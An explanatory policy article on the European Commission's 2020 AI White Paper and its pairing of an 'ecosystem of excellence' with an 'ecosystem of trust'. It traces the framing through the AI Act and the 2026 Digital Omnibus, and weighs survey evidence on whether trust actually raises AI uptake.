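# The EU's "ecosystem of excellence" and "ecosystem of trust" framing for AI regulation

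## The 2020 White Paper and its argument

The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission (the EU's executive body) published on 19 February 2020, divided the Commission's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) into an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust". Excellence meant investment in research, skills, data and computing, with help for firms and public bodies that wanted to use AI. Trust meant binding rules for the riskier uses. The Commission's case for pairing them was partly economic. It argued that rules help to create trust, that people and firms take up AI they can trust, and that a Europe that uses more AI competes better. On this view, regulation and investment serve the same goal. The pairing later shaped the AI Act, the regulation that the Commission proposed in April 2021.

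EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, describes white papers as documents containing proposals for EU action in a particular area. They are meant to start a debate with the public, interested groups, the European Parliament and the Council (where national governments sit), and so to reach political agreement. According to EU Monitor's reference page *White paper*, the EU treaties do not mention white papers as legal instruments, but the Commission considers comments on them when it drafts laws. The 2020 White Paper was therefore not binding. It set out options, many of them worded conditionally, and the Commission invited comments by 19 May 2020, a deadline it soon moved to 31 May. The paper did not cover military AI.

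### Where the framing came from

Most of the White Paper's ideas were already about two years old. The EU's AI strategy of April 2018, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), had three aims: stronger technology and wider uptake of AI by people, firms and public bodies; preparation for changes in work and society; and an ethical and legal framework. The Commission already treated trust as an economic asset, calling the EU's new data protection law a major step for building trust and writing that the EU's approach to technology "creates a competitive edge". That December, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a joint plan with the member states, set out some 70 actions on research, investment, skills and data. In it, the Commission described trust as "necessary for societies to accept and use AI".

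What "trustworthy" should mean was a job for outside experts. The Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The group presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

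- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and keep control
- technical robustness and safety, including a fallback plan if something goes wrong
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, which covers traceable decisions, explanations suited to the person affected, and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
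- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, including audits and a means of redress

The guidelines had no legal force. The European Commission backed the seven requirements on the same day in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for commercial as well as ethical reasons. It wrote that Europe's approach "aims at building a competitive advantage for European AI companies". More than 350 organisations then tested the group's checklist, and the Commission based its practical case for going beyond guidelines on their feedback. Existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight.

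The White Paper also responded to a political promise. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then about to become Commission president, announced plans to "regulate Artificial Intelligence" within 100 days of taking office, according to Kayser-Bril's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The article pointed out that on day 80 she had produced a white paper but no regulation. The European Commission's press release for the launch, *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), instead described the promise as one to "kick-start the debate" on human and ethical AI.

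A leaked draft suggests that the Commission had narrowed its legal options by December 2019. Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans* reported that the draft favoured mandatory rules for high-risk applications over two other options, a voluntary label for ethical AI and special obligations for public administrations, possibly with a temporary moratorium on facial recognition. In the White Paper, the Commission left out the moratorium and promised a "broad European debate" on facial recognition instead. It kept the label as a supplement for lower-risk systems.

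### The excellence half

The European Commission set out six numbered actions to build the ecosystem of excellence:

1. Revise the Coordinated Plan with the member states by the end of 2020.
2. Help create research and testing centres that combine European, national and private money.
3. Support networks of universities that can attract leading academics and offer master's programmes in AI.
4. Ensure that each member state has at least one digital innovation hub (a centre that helps smaller firms adopt technology) with a strong specialism in AI, and launch a €100 million pilot scheme of equity finance.
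5. Form a public-private partnership in AI, data and robotics.
6. Open talks with healthcare, rural administrations and public service operators, leading to an "Adopt AI programme" that would help public bodies buy AI systems.

Much of this concerns the adoption of AI as well as its development. The sixth action directly creates demand for AI, and the hubs are largely for firms that will never train their own models.

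The White Paper's headline target, carried over from the Commission's 2018 strategy, was over €20 billion a year of public and private AI investment across the EU for the next decade. The Coordinated Plan had put the public share at €7 billion a year and proposed at least €1 billion a year from the EU's own programmes, about a twentieth of the overall target. The 2018 strategy had estimated public and private research and development spending on AI in the EU at €4–5 billion in 2017, so meeting the target required a four- or fivefold rise.

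To show how far Europe had fallen behind, the White Paper compared investment in AI in 2016: some €3.2 billion in Europe, around €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The 2018 strategy drew on the same report by the consultancy McKinsey, but gave ranges and made clear that they covered only private investment: €2.4–3.2 billion for Europe, €12.1–18.6 billion for North America and €6.5–9.7 billion for Asia. The White Paper used the top of Europe's range and the bottom of the other two, which made Europe's lag look smaller. Its figures put North American investment at nearly four times Europe's, whereas the opposite ends of the ranges would put it at nearly eight times. The choice was odd, since the wider gap would have strengthened the case for spending.

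### The trust half

In 2020, rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights, product safety and liability already applied to AI, but the European Commission saw gaps in how they worked. A job applicant rejected by an opaque system may be unable to prove discrimination. Product safety law mainly covered risks present when a product goes on sale, but software updates and machine learning can change the product afterwards. General safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. The Commission concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed". The legislation's mandatory requirements would apply only to high-risk AI, to avoid a disproportionate burden, especially on small firms.

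An application would be high-risk if it met two conditions. First, it had to belong to a sector where significant risks are to be expected. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. Second, the particular use had to be likely to create significant risks. The Commission suggested judging this by whether the use would have legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights, pose a risk of injury, death or serious damage, or have effects that people could not reasonably avoid.

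The White Paper gives the example of a hospital's appointment scheduling system. Healthcare is a listed sector, so the system meets the sector condition. But a flaw in it "will normally not pose risks of such significance as to justify legislative intervention", so it does not meet the use condition, and only existing law applies. A system in the same hospital that reads scans for tumours would meet both conditions, because a missed tumour can kill. The word "normally" sensibly leaves room for exceptions. If the scheduling software also decided which patients were urgent, an error could delay treatment for someone seriously ill, and the new requirements might then apply.

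The White Paper made exceptions to the sector condition. AI used in recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, would "always" count as high-risk, whatever the sector, because of what is at stake for individuals and because EU law already protects equality in employment. Without this exception, a supermarket chain's system for sifting job applications would not count as high-risk, however badly it treated applicants, if the final list of risky sectors left out retail, which is not among the Commission's examples. The White Paper treated remote biometric identification (picking people out at a distance, for instance by facial recognition in public places) and other intrusive surveillance in the same way. The exceptions are sound, but they weaken the case for the sector condition, since they imply that a use of AI can be dangerous outside the risky sectors.

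For high-risk systems, the Commission proposed six kinds of requirement. Training data would have to be broad enough to cover the relevant situations and representative enough to avoid prohibited discrimination. Developers would keep records of the data and of how they built and tested the system, so that authorities could trace a bad decision to its source. They would also provide information on the system's capabilities, limits and expected accuracy, and citizens would be told when they were dealing with an AI system. Systems would have to be robust and accurate, cope with errors and resist attack. Human oversight could take several forms. For example, a person might approve every refusal of a social security benefit before it takes effect, review a refused credit card application afterwards, or be able to stop a driverless car while it is moving. The sixth kind of requirement applied specifically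 to remote biometric identification. The list clearly draws on the High-Level Expert Group's requirements, but it omits societal and environmental well-being.

Before a high-risk system reached the market, it would go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. The EU already has such assessments for many products, and the European Commission wanted to use the existing mechanisms where it could. The check might include testing, inspection or certification, and might extend to the algorithms and the training data. A system that failed could need retraining. The Commission acknowledged that a prior check is poorly suited to verifying compliance with the duty to provide information, and that a system that keeps learning may need repeated assessments. National authorities would also monitor systems in use. These rules would apply to any company offering AI in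 the EU, wherever its headquarters.

The White Paper also proposed a voluntary labelling scheme for AI systems that were not high-risk. A supplier could choose to follow the requirements for high-risk systems, or a similar set written for the scheme, and receive a quality label. Once it used the label, the requirements would bind it.

### The argument behind the pairing

The Commission never set out its reasoning in one place. The sentences are scattered through the White Paper, but together they make three claims:

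1. Lack of trust holds back the uptake of AI.
2. Clear, binding rules raise citizens' trust and give firms legal certainty.
3. Wider uptake makes Europe more competitive.

The first claim opens the chapter on regulation, where the European Commission wrote, without citing evidence, that "lack of trust is a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The Commission had made a stronger claim in the introduction: "Trustworthiness is also a prerequisite for its uptake." This is also a different claim, because trust is an attitude of the person who relies on a system, while trustworthiness is whatever makes the system deserve that trust, and a system can have either without the other. Taken literally, the introduction's claim is hard to reconcile with a figure a few pages later, that over half of Europe's top manufacturers were already using AI in their operations, before any of the proposed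 rules existed. The weaker claim, that more trust would mean more uptake, is the one worth testing.

The Commission's second claim was that a clear European framework "would build trust among consumers and businesses in AI" and so speed up uptake. According to the introduction, citizens would gain "the confidence to take up AI applications", and companies and public bodies would gain "the legal certainty to innovate using AI". Legal certainty was closely tied to the single market. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for a five-level system of regulation, Denmark had launched a prototype data ethics seal and Malta a voluntary certification scheme, and a firm selling across the EU might soon have faced a different regime in each country. A single set of rules would remove that problem without any increase in consumer trust, so it could speed up uptake even if the first claim were false.

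The third claim is in the conclusion, where the European Commission wrote of "efficiency and productivity gains that can strengthen the competitiveness of European industry". This claim concerns firms that use AI. A German machine-builder can become more productive with American software without helping European AI companies. The Commission hoped to help those companies as well, through investment, a unified home market and, as it had written in 2019, an ethical approach to AI that would build on Europe's reputation for safe, high-quality products. But foreign suppliers can meet the same rules and earn the same label, so greater uptake of AI would not by itself give European suppliers an advantage.

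The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI that meets the rules deserves trust. The Commission came closest to stating this in the passage on the voluntary label, which would let firms that met the requirements "signal that their AI-enabled products and services are trustworthy". A year earlier, it had endorsed guidelines in which obeying the law was only one of three components of trustworthy AI. New rules on oversight and robustness would write parts of the other two into law, but a system could still meet the rules without meeting the guidelines' full definition of trustworthy AI.

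The other assumption is that uptake is worth promoting. The White Paper states on its first page a "twin objective of promoting the uptake of AI and of addressing the risks" of certain uses, and later calls it "essential" that public administrations, hospitals and transport services "rapidly begin to deploy" AI. It supports this with examples of benefits, such as better diagnosis and cleaner transport, and its conclusion adds that AI must be human-centric, ethical and sustainable. It does not discuss whether some services might do better with less AI.

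The Commission hedged the argument in two places. It named lack of investment and skills alongside lack of trust as obstacles to uptake, so the level of uptake after the rules take effect would not show whether they had built trust. It also called an ecosystem of trust "a policy objective in itself". If the rules protect people from discrimination or injury, they would still have a justification even if they did not lead more firms to adopt AI.

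### How the Commission promoted it

Presenting the package, von der Leyen (2020) said in *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy* that she wanted citizens to trust the new technology and wanted its applications to "deserve the trust of our citizens". She thus distinguished trust from trustworthiness more carefully than the White Paper did. She said that high-risk AI would have to be tested and certified before it reached the single market, as cars, cosmetics and toys are. This was firmer than the White Paper, which proposed prior checks for only some of the requirements. She ended by encouraging businesses to develop AI and citizens "to feel confident to use it".

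In *European Commission President talks about shaping Europe's digital future*, an article that ran the same day in newspapers across Europe, von der Leyen (2020) conceded that for many people technology, and especially those who own it, "have not yet earned that trust". She blamed disinformation and online platforms that misuse their customers' data. Her remedy was "not more regulation, but practical safeguards". This fits awkwardly with the White Paper's proposal for new law, though she allowed elsewhere in the article that legislation might be necessary. A year later, EU Reporter's *President von der Leyen at the Masters of Digital 2021 event* (2021) reports that she told an industry audience the coming measures on data and AI would create more certainty for businesses and customers.

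The best-known slogan for the framing, "On Artificial Intelligence, trust is a must, not a nice to have", came later still. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, made the statement in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the Commission's press release of 21 April 2021 announcing the proposed AI Act. She added that by setting the standards the EU could remain competitive. The text of her *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference* on the proposal omits the slogan but includes the argument. She said that the two ecosystems go "hand in hand" and that trust is something to build "if we want people and businesses to embrace AI solutions".

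## From the White Paper to the AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The consultation on the White Paper closed on 14 June 2020 with more than 1,250 replies. Most came through an online questionnaire that anyone could choose to answer, so the percentages describe interested parties and not Europeans in general.

The White Paper's investment proposals were popular. AENEAS, an electronics industry association, reported in *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) that 90% of respondents rated action on skills as important or very important, while 88% said the same of support for research and 87% of coordination with the member states. Some respondents, including AENEAS, represent organisations that compete for EU research money, so the high scores are unsurprising.

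Opinions on regulation varied more. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework, 33% thought changes to existing law could be enough, and only 3% considered current law sufficient. Three-quarters therefore wanted some legal change, but fewer than half wanted the new framework that the Commission was leaning towards. According to Wahl (2020), in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, 42.5% supported the Commission's plan to limit new requirements to high-risk AI, while 30.6% were sceptical. Among businesses, support was 54.6%.

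Concern about harm was much more widespread. About 90% rated possible breaches of fundamental rights as an important or very important concern, and 87% said the same of discrimination. These answers support rules that protect people, but they are weak evidence for the Commission's economic argument, because someone can worry about discrimination and still use AI every day.

### Governments, business and campaigners

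Businesses and many governments accepted the pairing of trust with excellence and used it to argue for light regulation. The employers' confederation BusinessEurope wrote in *AI: A European approach to excellence and trust* (2020) that policymakers should pursue trust with "the goal of enabling its excellence in Europe in mind".

In October 2020, Denmark and 13 other EU countries took a similar position in a paper titled *Innovative and Trustworthy AI: Two Sides of the Same Coin*. The signatories included France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, but not Germany. The governments called trust "a prerequisite for the uptake of the technology", again without citing evidence. They wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule", and favoured supplementing existing law with voluntary measures such as a European label.

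They also criticized the White Paper's two-part test for high-risk AI. They argued that judging risk only by sector and application would classify too much AI as high-risk and reflect only how AI had been used so far. They wanted regulators to consider the severity and probability of harm. The complaint about breadth seems overstated, since a system normally had to meet both conditions and the second already concerned significant risk. The complaint that the test was static is stronger, because a list of risky sectors drawn up in 2020 would miss dangerous uses that later appeared in other sectors.

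The journalist Samuel Stolton reported in June 2020 that the digital rights group Access Now had used its reply to renew its call for explicit bans on certain technologies, which the White Paper did not propose. Requirements on accuracy and documentation would not satisfy someone who thinks that a use of AI should not exist, because a more accurate facial recognition system, for example, is also a better tool for mass surveillance.

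### The April 2021 package

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act together with a revised Coordinated Plan and new rules on machinery. In an accompanying communication, it described its AI policy as "two-pronged" and presented the package as a milestone for both ecosystems. At the press conference, Vestager said that the regulation was "to create trust" and the plan "to guarantee excellence", and that together they would strengthen the uptake of AI.

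The regulation would bind companies and public bodies directly, with fines of up to 6% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover for breaking a ban. But the plan only coordinated spending by the Commission and the member states, and set no penalties for missing its targets. Vestager said the plan would steer money from the EU programmes Horizon Europe and Digital Europe to where Europe needed it most, such as high-performance computing and facilities for testing AI.

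She explained the regulation as a pyramid with four levels of risk:

- **Minimal risk:** most AI, such as spam filters, faces no new restrictions.
- **Limited risk:** a chatbot that helps someone book a ticket must make clear that it is a machine.
- **High risk:** systems that sort job applications, assess mortgage applicants or form part of medical devices must meet requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity.
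- **Unacceptable risk:** the law bans a few uses outright, such as a talking toy that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous, or social scoring, which ranks people by their behaviour.

The pyramid simplifies the law a little, because the levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants must meet the high-risk requirements and also tell applicants that it is a machine.

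### What changed between 2020 and 2024

Parliament and the Council then negotiated for more than two years. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, and they reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares the adopted text with the two earlier versions.

| | White Paper (2020) | Proposal (2021) | AI Act as adopted (2024) |
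|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk test | Risky sector plus risky use, with exceptions such as recruitment | Certain regulated products and their safety components, plus a list of uses | Same two routes, with an exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk |
| Bans | None | Four, including social scoring by public authorities | Eight, including all social scoring, and emotion recognition at work and in education (with medical and safety exceptions) |
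| Remote biometric identification | Always high-risk; a public debate on facial recognition | Ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk | Same structure, with stricter safeguards, including for searches of recorded footage |
| Requirements | Data, records, information, robustness and accuracy, human oversight | Much the same, plus risk management | Much the same, plus a fundamental rights assessment by some users |
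| Conformity assessment | Prior check, through existing mechanisms where possible | Self-assessment for most listed uses; existing procedures for products | Largely as proposed |
| Voluntary label | For AI that is not high-risk | No label; voluntary codes of conduct | No label; voluntary codes of conduct |

The Commission's 2021 proposal dropped the condition that a high-risk system must belong to a risky sector. Classification by use, which the White Paper had allowed only as an exception, became the general rule, so a supermarket's software for sifting job applications now counts as high-risk. The final Act moved further towards the 14 governments' position. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and it exempts listed systems that, for example, perform only a narrow procedural task. The supplier decides whether its system is exempt, but must document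 that assessment. The criticism about a static picture still has some force, since the Commission can add new uses only within the eight areas that the Act already lists, such as education, employment and policing, and covering a dangerous use outside them would require new legislation.

Campaigners won part of what they wanted. The number of banned practices rose from zero to eight, but the police may still use live facial recognition in public for narrow purposes such as searching for a missing child. Emotion recognition remains legal in many settings outside work and education.

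The 14 governments did not get the voluntary label, which they had expected to show people "which applications to trust". High-risk systems carry the CE mark, familiar from toys and electrical goods, but most AI has no equivalent. The lack of a label weakened the economic argument, because consumers find it hard to reward a trustworthy product they cannot recognise. The assessment behind the CE mark is also less independent than von der Leyen's 2020 comparison with car testing suggested, because the supplier checks its own system for most listed uses, including recruitment.

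The largest addition concerned general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write text, analyse data or produce code. The White Paper judged AI by its use, and these models have no single use. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for them either. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, days before the Council settled its position. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires developers to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

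### The purpose in Article 1

The Act itself also includes the economic argument. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 1*, the Act's purpose is to improve the single market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. The 2021 proposal had no such statement of purpose; its first article only listed the rules that followed.

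The wording of Article 1 is narrower than the White Paper's "twin objective", which did not limit uptake to trustworthy AI. A hospital that buys an unreliable diagnostic system adds to the uptake of AI but does not advance the Act's purpose. The article also mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. This restores, at least as an aim, some of the societal and environmental well-being that the White Paper left out of its requirements.

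The word "while" leaves the ranking of the aims unclear. Protection could be a condition that any promotion of AI must meet, or the two aims could be weighed against each other. Most of the Act's binding duties concern protection. The Act promotes uptake mainly through common rules and support for innovators, such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under supervision.

### Delivery of the excellence half

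The investment plans had no comparable legal backing and were carried out unevenly. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors reported that the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. It criticised the Commission for coordinating poorly with the member states and for leaving its investment targets unchanged since 2018. Most of the period from 2018 to 2020 came before the White Paper, so the widening gap is weak evidence of how well the paper's six actions worked. It does reflect badly on the target of €20 billion a year, which the Commission could have reconsidered in 2020.

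In 2025 the Commission renewed this half of the policy with two programmes. The AI Continent Action Plan, published in April, focused largely on computing power, with "AI factories" built around public supercomputers and a few much larger "gigafactories". The Apply AI Strategy, published in October, focused on adoption. It is the closest successor to the White Paper's planned "Adopt AI programme", but covers ten industrial sectors as well as public services.

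There is still little evidence of results. The European Commission marked the strategy's first anniversary with a conference for nearly 1,000 people and an award for start-ups, but its press release of 16 November 2026, *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe's AI innovation and uptake*, gave no figures on adoption. Two months earlier, Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, that the EU had begun to take digital sovereignty seriously but had not managed to reduce its reliance on foreign technology "on the ground".

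### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk requirements were the core of the White Paper's ecosystem of trust, and they were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

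The EU's lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to comply, were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. They argued that applying the rules anyway would have made compliance much more expensive. This is a good argument, because a small company selling recruitment software would have had to prove that its system was accurate and robust enough before anyone had agreed on how to measure that. Large competitors with legal departments would have coped better.

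The delay also reduced the legal certainty that the White Paper had promised companies. Firms that had prepared for August 2026 learned in the last weeks before the deadline that they had not needed to hurry, and they may be slower to prepare next time.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". His accusation is about who influenced the Omnibus, and it could be true even though the standards were late.

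A more practical objection is that the delay leaves people without some of the Act's protections for longer, although the lawmakers maintained that they were not reducing the level of protection. If recruitment software unfairly rejects an applicant in January 2027, for example, its supplier will not yet have had to meet the requirements on data and human oversight. The effect can last well beyond the new deadline, because a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply may go on selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The original Act already contained a grace period for existing systems, but the delay gives suppliers 16 more months to qualify listed systems for it.

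The European Union also permanently reduced some duties. Employers must still take measures to help staff who work with AI learn about it, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it sufficiently. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

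The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area by adding bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also cover general image generators whose suppliers have failed to take reasonable precautions against such use. The Act now contains ten bans.

By December 2026 the bans and the rules for general-purpose models were in force, although the White Paper had proposed neither. Its main proposal, the requirements for high-risk AI, had still not taken effect almost seven years after it was published. Figures on AI adoption up to 2026 therefore cannot show whether complying with those requirements raises trust or uptake, although some companies may have changed their behaviour in anticipation.

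### Pacing the frontier and speeding up industry

The White Paper had dealt with harmful uses of AI, but in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen spoke of the models themselves, warning about hacking and systems that improve themselves. She called on Europe to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that the EU would bring together the leading laboratories to discuss how public authorities could help. Von der Leyen also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models, and called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place".

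"Without addressing these risks, we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities", she said, in a passage that the Commission chose for its summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026). As in 2020, she presented safety as a route to the benefits of AI, though this time the passage did not mention trust.

Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament doubted that Europe could do much, since most leading developers are based elsewhere. They have a point, because the EU can set conditions for models sold in Europe, wherever their developers are, but cannot directly decide how fast a laboratory in California trains the next one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed her directness but found the plan incomplete. He told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacked clear red lines, independent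 evaluation of the most powerful systems and an answer to what it would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

Von der Leyen also said that Europe could gain the most value from frontier technology without developing it. This ambition for European developers is much more modest than the White Paper's, and it relies on uptake for nearly all the economic benefit. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface accepted that Europe need not win the race to build the largest models, but warned that it needs enough expertise in models and hardware to keep any advantage in applying them.

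The plan for uptake followed on 30 November, when Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented the non-binding report "Europe's industrial AI opportunity – A human-centric blueprint". It aims to speed up the use of AI in key industries by 2030 and to move from research to implementation in months instead of years, according to The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026). Gaveas (2026), in the HuffPost Greece article *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, reports that it proposes ten measures and six priority sectors, along with reforms to taxation and the welfare state. Snabe said Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If he is right, companies will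 have to make many of their AI decisions before the high-risk requirements apply.

The Commission seems largely to have dropped the phrase "excellence and trust" from its main announcements. It put both words in the title of its April 2021 press release, but used the pair in neither the AI passage of its summary of the 2026 speech nor its November release on the Apply AI Strategy. The November release refers to competitiveness, innovation and uptake. The idea of trustworthy AI remains mainly in the law, where the Omnibus repeats the aim of Article 1.

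## Does trust raise uptake, and uptake competitiveness?

In its February 2020 White Paper, the European Commission wrote that lack of trust was a main factor holding back AI. It was already paying for a survey that could test this claim, but interviewers telephoned the 8,661 EU firms between 16 January and 9 March, so the results came too late for the White Paper. Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues (2020) concluded in *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence* that the main obstacles were internal to firms, above all a shortage of skills and the cost of AI.

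### What stops firms from using AI

The interviewers asked firms whether each of 15 possible obstacles applied to them and, if so, whether it was a major barrier. According to the full results (European Commission, 2020), 57% of the firms to which the obstacle applied called the difficulty of hiring skilled staff a major barrier, and 52% said the same of cost. Citizens' lack of trust ranked eleventh, at 28%. The gap between hiring and trust is wider among all firms, of which roughly 48% had major difficulty hiring and roughly 18% saw citizens' distrust as a major barrier.

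Firms' own trust in AI may have mattered more. About 40% said a major barrier was that complex algorithms are "difficult to understand and trust", which ranked fifth among the barriers. But the question combines understanding with trust, and a firm that does not understand an algorithm may need training more than a new law.

The survey gives the Commission some support on particular technologies. The researchers compared firms that already used a technology with firms that planned to, reasoning that an obstacle felt more strongly by the second group had probably stopped others from adopting. The two groups differed significantly on citizens' distrust for six of the ten technologies. The difference was largest for recommendation engines and autonomous machines, which the public often meets directly, and was not significant for process automation. But for all ten technologies, the groups differed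 more on lack of skills among existing staff than on distrust. The researchers warned that the two groups might differ in other ways, or that firms might worry less once they had experience with a technology.

Only 7% of the firms contacted for the 2020 survey took part, and 42% of participants in the EU said they used AI. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) puts the share at 8.1% in 2023, among firms with at least ten employees. The survey therefore either attracted firms interested in AI or defined AI very broadly, so its ranking of obstacles is more useful than its percentages.

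Newer surveys show a similar ranking, but with legal worries higher up. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's advisory AI Council, analyses Eurostat's 2025 data. Among firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 70.3% cited a lack of expertise, 53.6% unclear legal consequences and 52.7% fear of breaching data protection rules. AI World adds that 38.4% cited cost. Only 17.8% thought AI would not be useful.

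These firms made up 11.1% of those in the survey's scope. Another 20% already used AI, so about seven in ten had never considered it. Eurostat has no figures on their reasons.

Eurostat does not offer distrust as a reason for not using AI either. The nearest option is ethical considerations. In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that 3.45% of all medium-sized firms chose it, while 10.51% chose lack of expertise. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) covers a study of euro-area firms in which ethics ranked higher, after skills and data privacy.

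The most recent survey, a Eurobarometer poll of small and medium-sized companies published in October 2026, covered trust in AI, but only for decisions about staff. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 49% of the companies did not trust AI or automated systems with these decisions, yet 42% used such systems, and 90% said that people took the decisions. Distrust of this kind limits what a firm delegates to AI more than whether it uses AI at all. For example, a manager who distrusts scheduling software can still let it draft the rota and then correct it.

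| Barrier | European Commission, 2020 | AI Council at BCCI and AI World, 2025 data | EUbusiness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 57% (hiring), 45% (existing staff) | 70% | 48% |
| Cost | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| Legal uncertainty | 33% (liability), 29% (need for new laws) | 54% | 49% |
| Data protection | 33% (strict standards for data exchange) | 53% | No figure |
| Trust | 40% (algorithms hard to understand and trust), 28% (citizens' distrust) | Not an option | 49% (staff decisions only) |

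The surveys used different questions and different groups of firms, so the percentages are comparable within a column but not across a row.

### People who use AI without trusting it

Individuals also use AI that they do not fully trust. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. They found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents must have used AI regularly while being unwilling to trust it.

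This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the risks differ so much between uses. Someone may ask a chatbot to polish an email, where a mistake does little harm, and still not want AI to choose their medical treatment. In a 2025 Eurostat survey, 32.7% of people in the EU said they had used generative AI in the previous three months. Much of that is everyday use, for which the White Paper proposed no mandatory requirements.

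Gillespie and colleagues found that countries with more trust in AI also use it more, and that both are higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. This fits the Commission's claim that trust raises uptake. But the same pattern could arise if people come to trust AI by using it, or if something else, such as younger populations being more open to new technology, raises both.

In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed before the release of ChatGPT, people became less trusting of AI and more worried about it while use grew. Among European firms, uptake rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, though part of the rise came from Eurostat adding an eighth technology to its definition in 2025. Growth has since been even faster in Finland, where 55% of firms used AI in spring 2026, 17 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises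 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Cheap, useful products are a more likely cause of this growth than a sudden rise in trust.

Lack of trust may well hold back medical AI or driverless vehicles, where users risk more, but among the reasons European firms in general were not using AI, it came third, well behind a lack of skills and cost.

### Whether rules make people more trusting

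The Commission's second claim was that binding rules would create trust. Many people want rules. In the Melbourne study, 70% of respondents said that AI regulation was necessary, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. But they would not necessarily trust AI more once they had the rules. In 2023, an earlier study by the same team found that people who considered the current safeguards adequate were much more likely to trust AI, but a trusting person is probably also quicker to believe that the safeguards work.

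Experiments can avoid this problem by showing otherwise similar people different information. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues tested certification labels through 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. Labels increased both trust and willingness to use AI, and the effect was stronger when the stakes were high. This is the best evidence for the Commission's theory, although participants judged imagined situations and did not have to hand over their own money or medical records.

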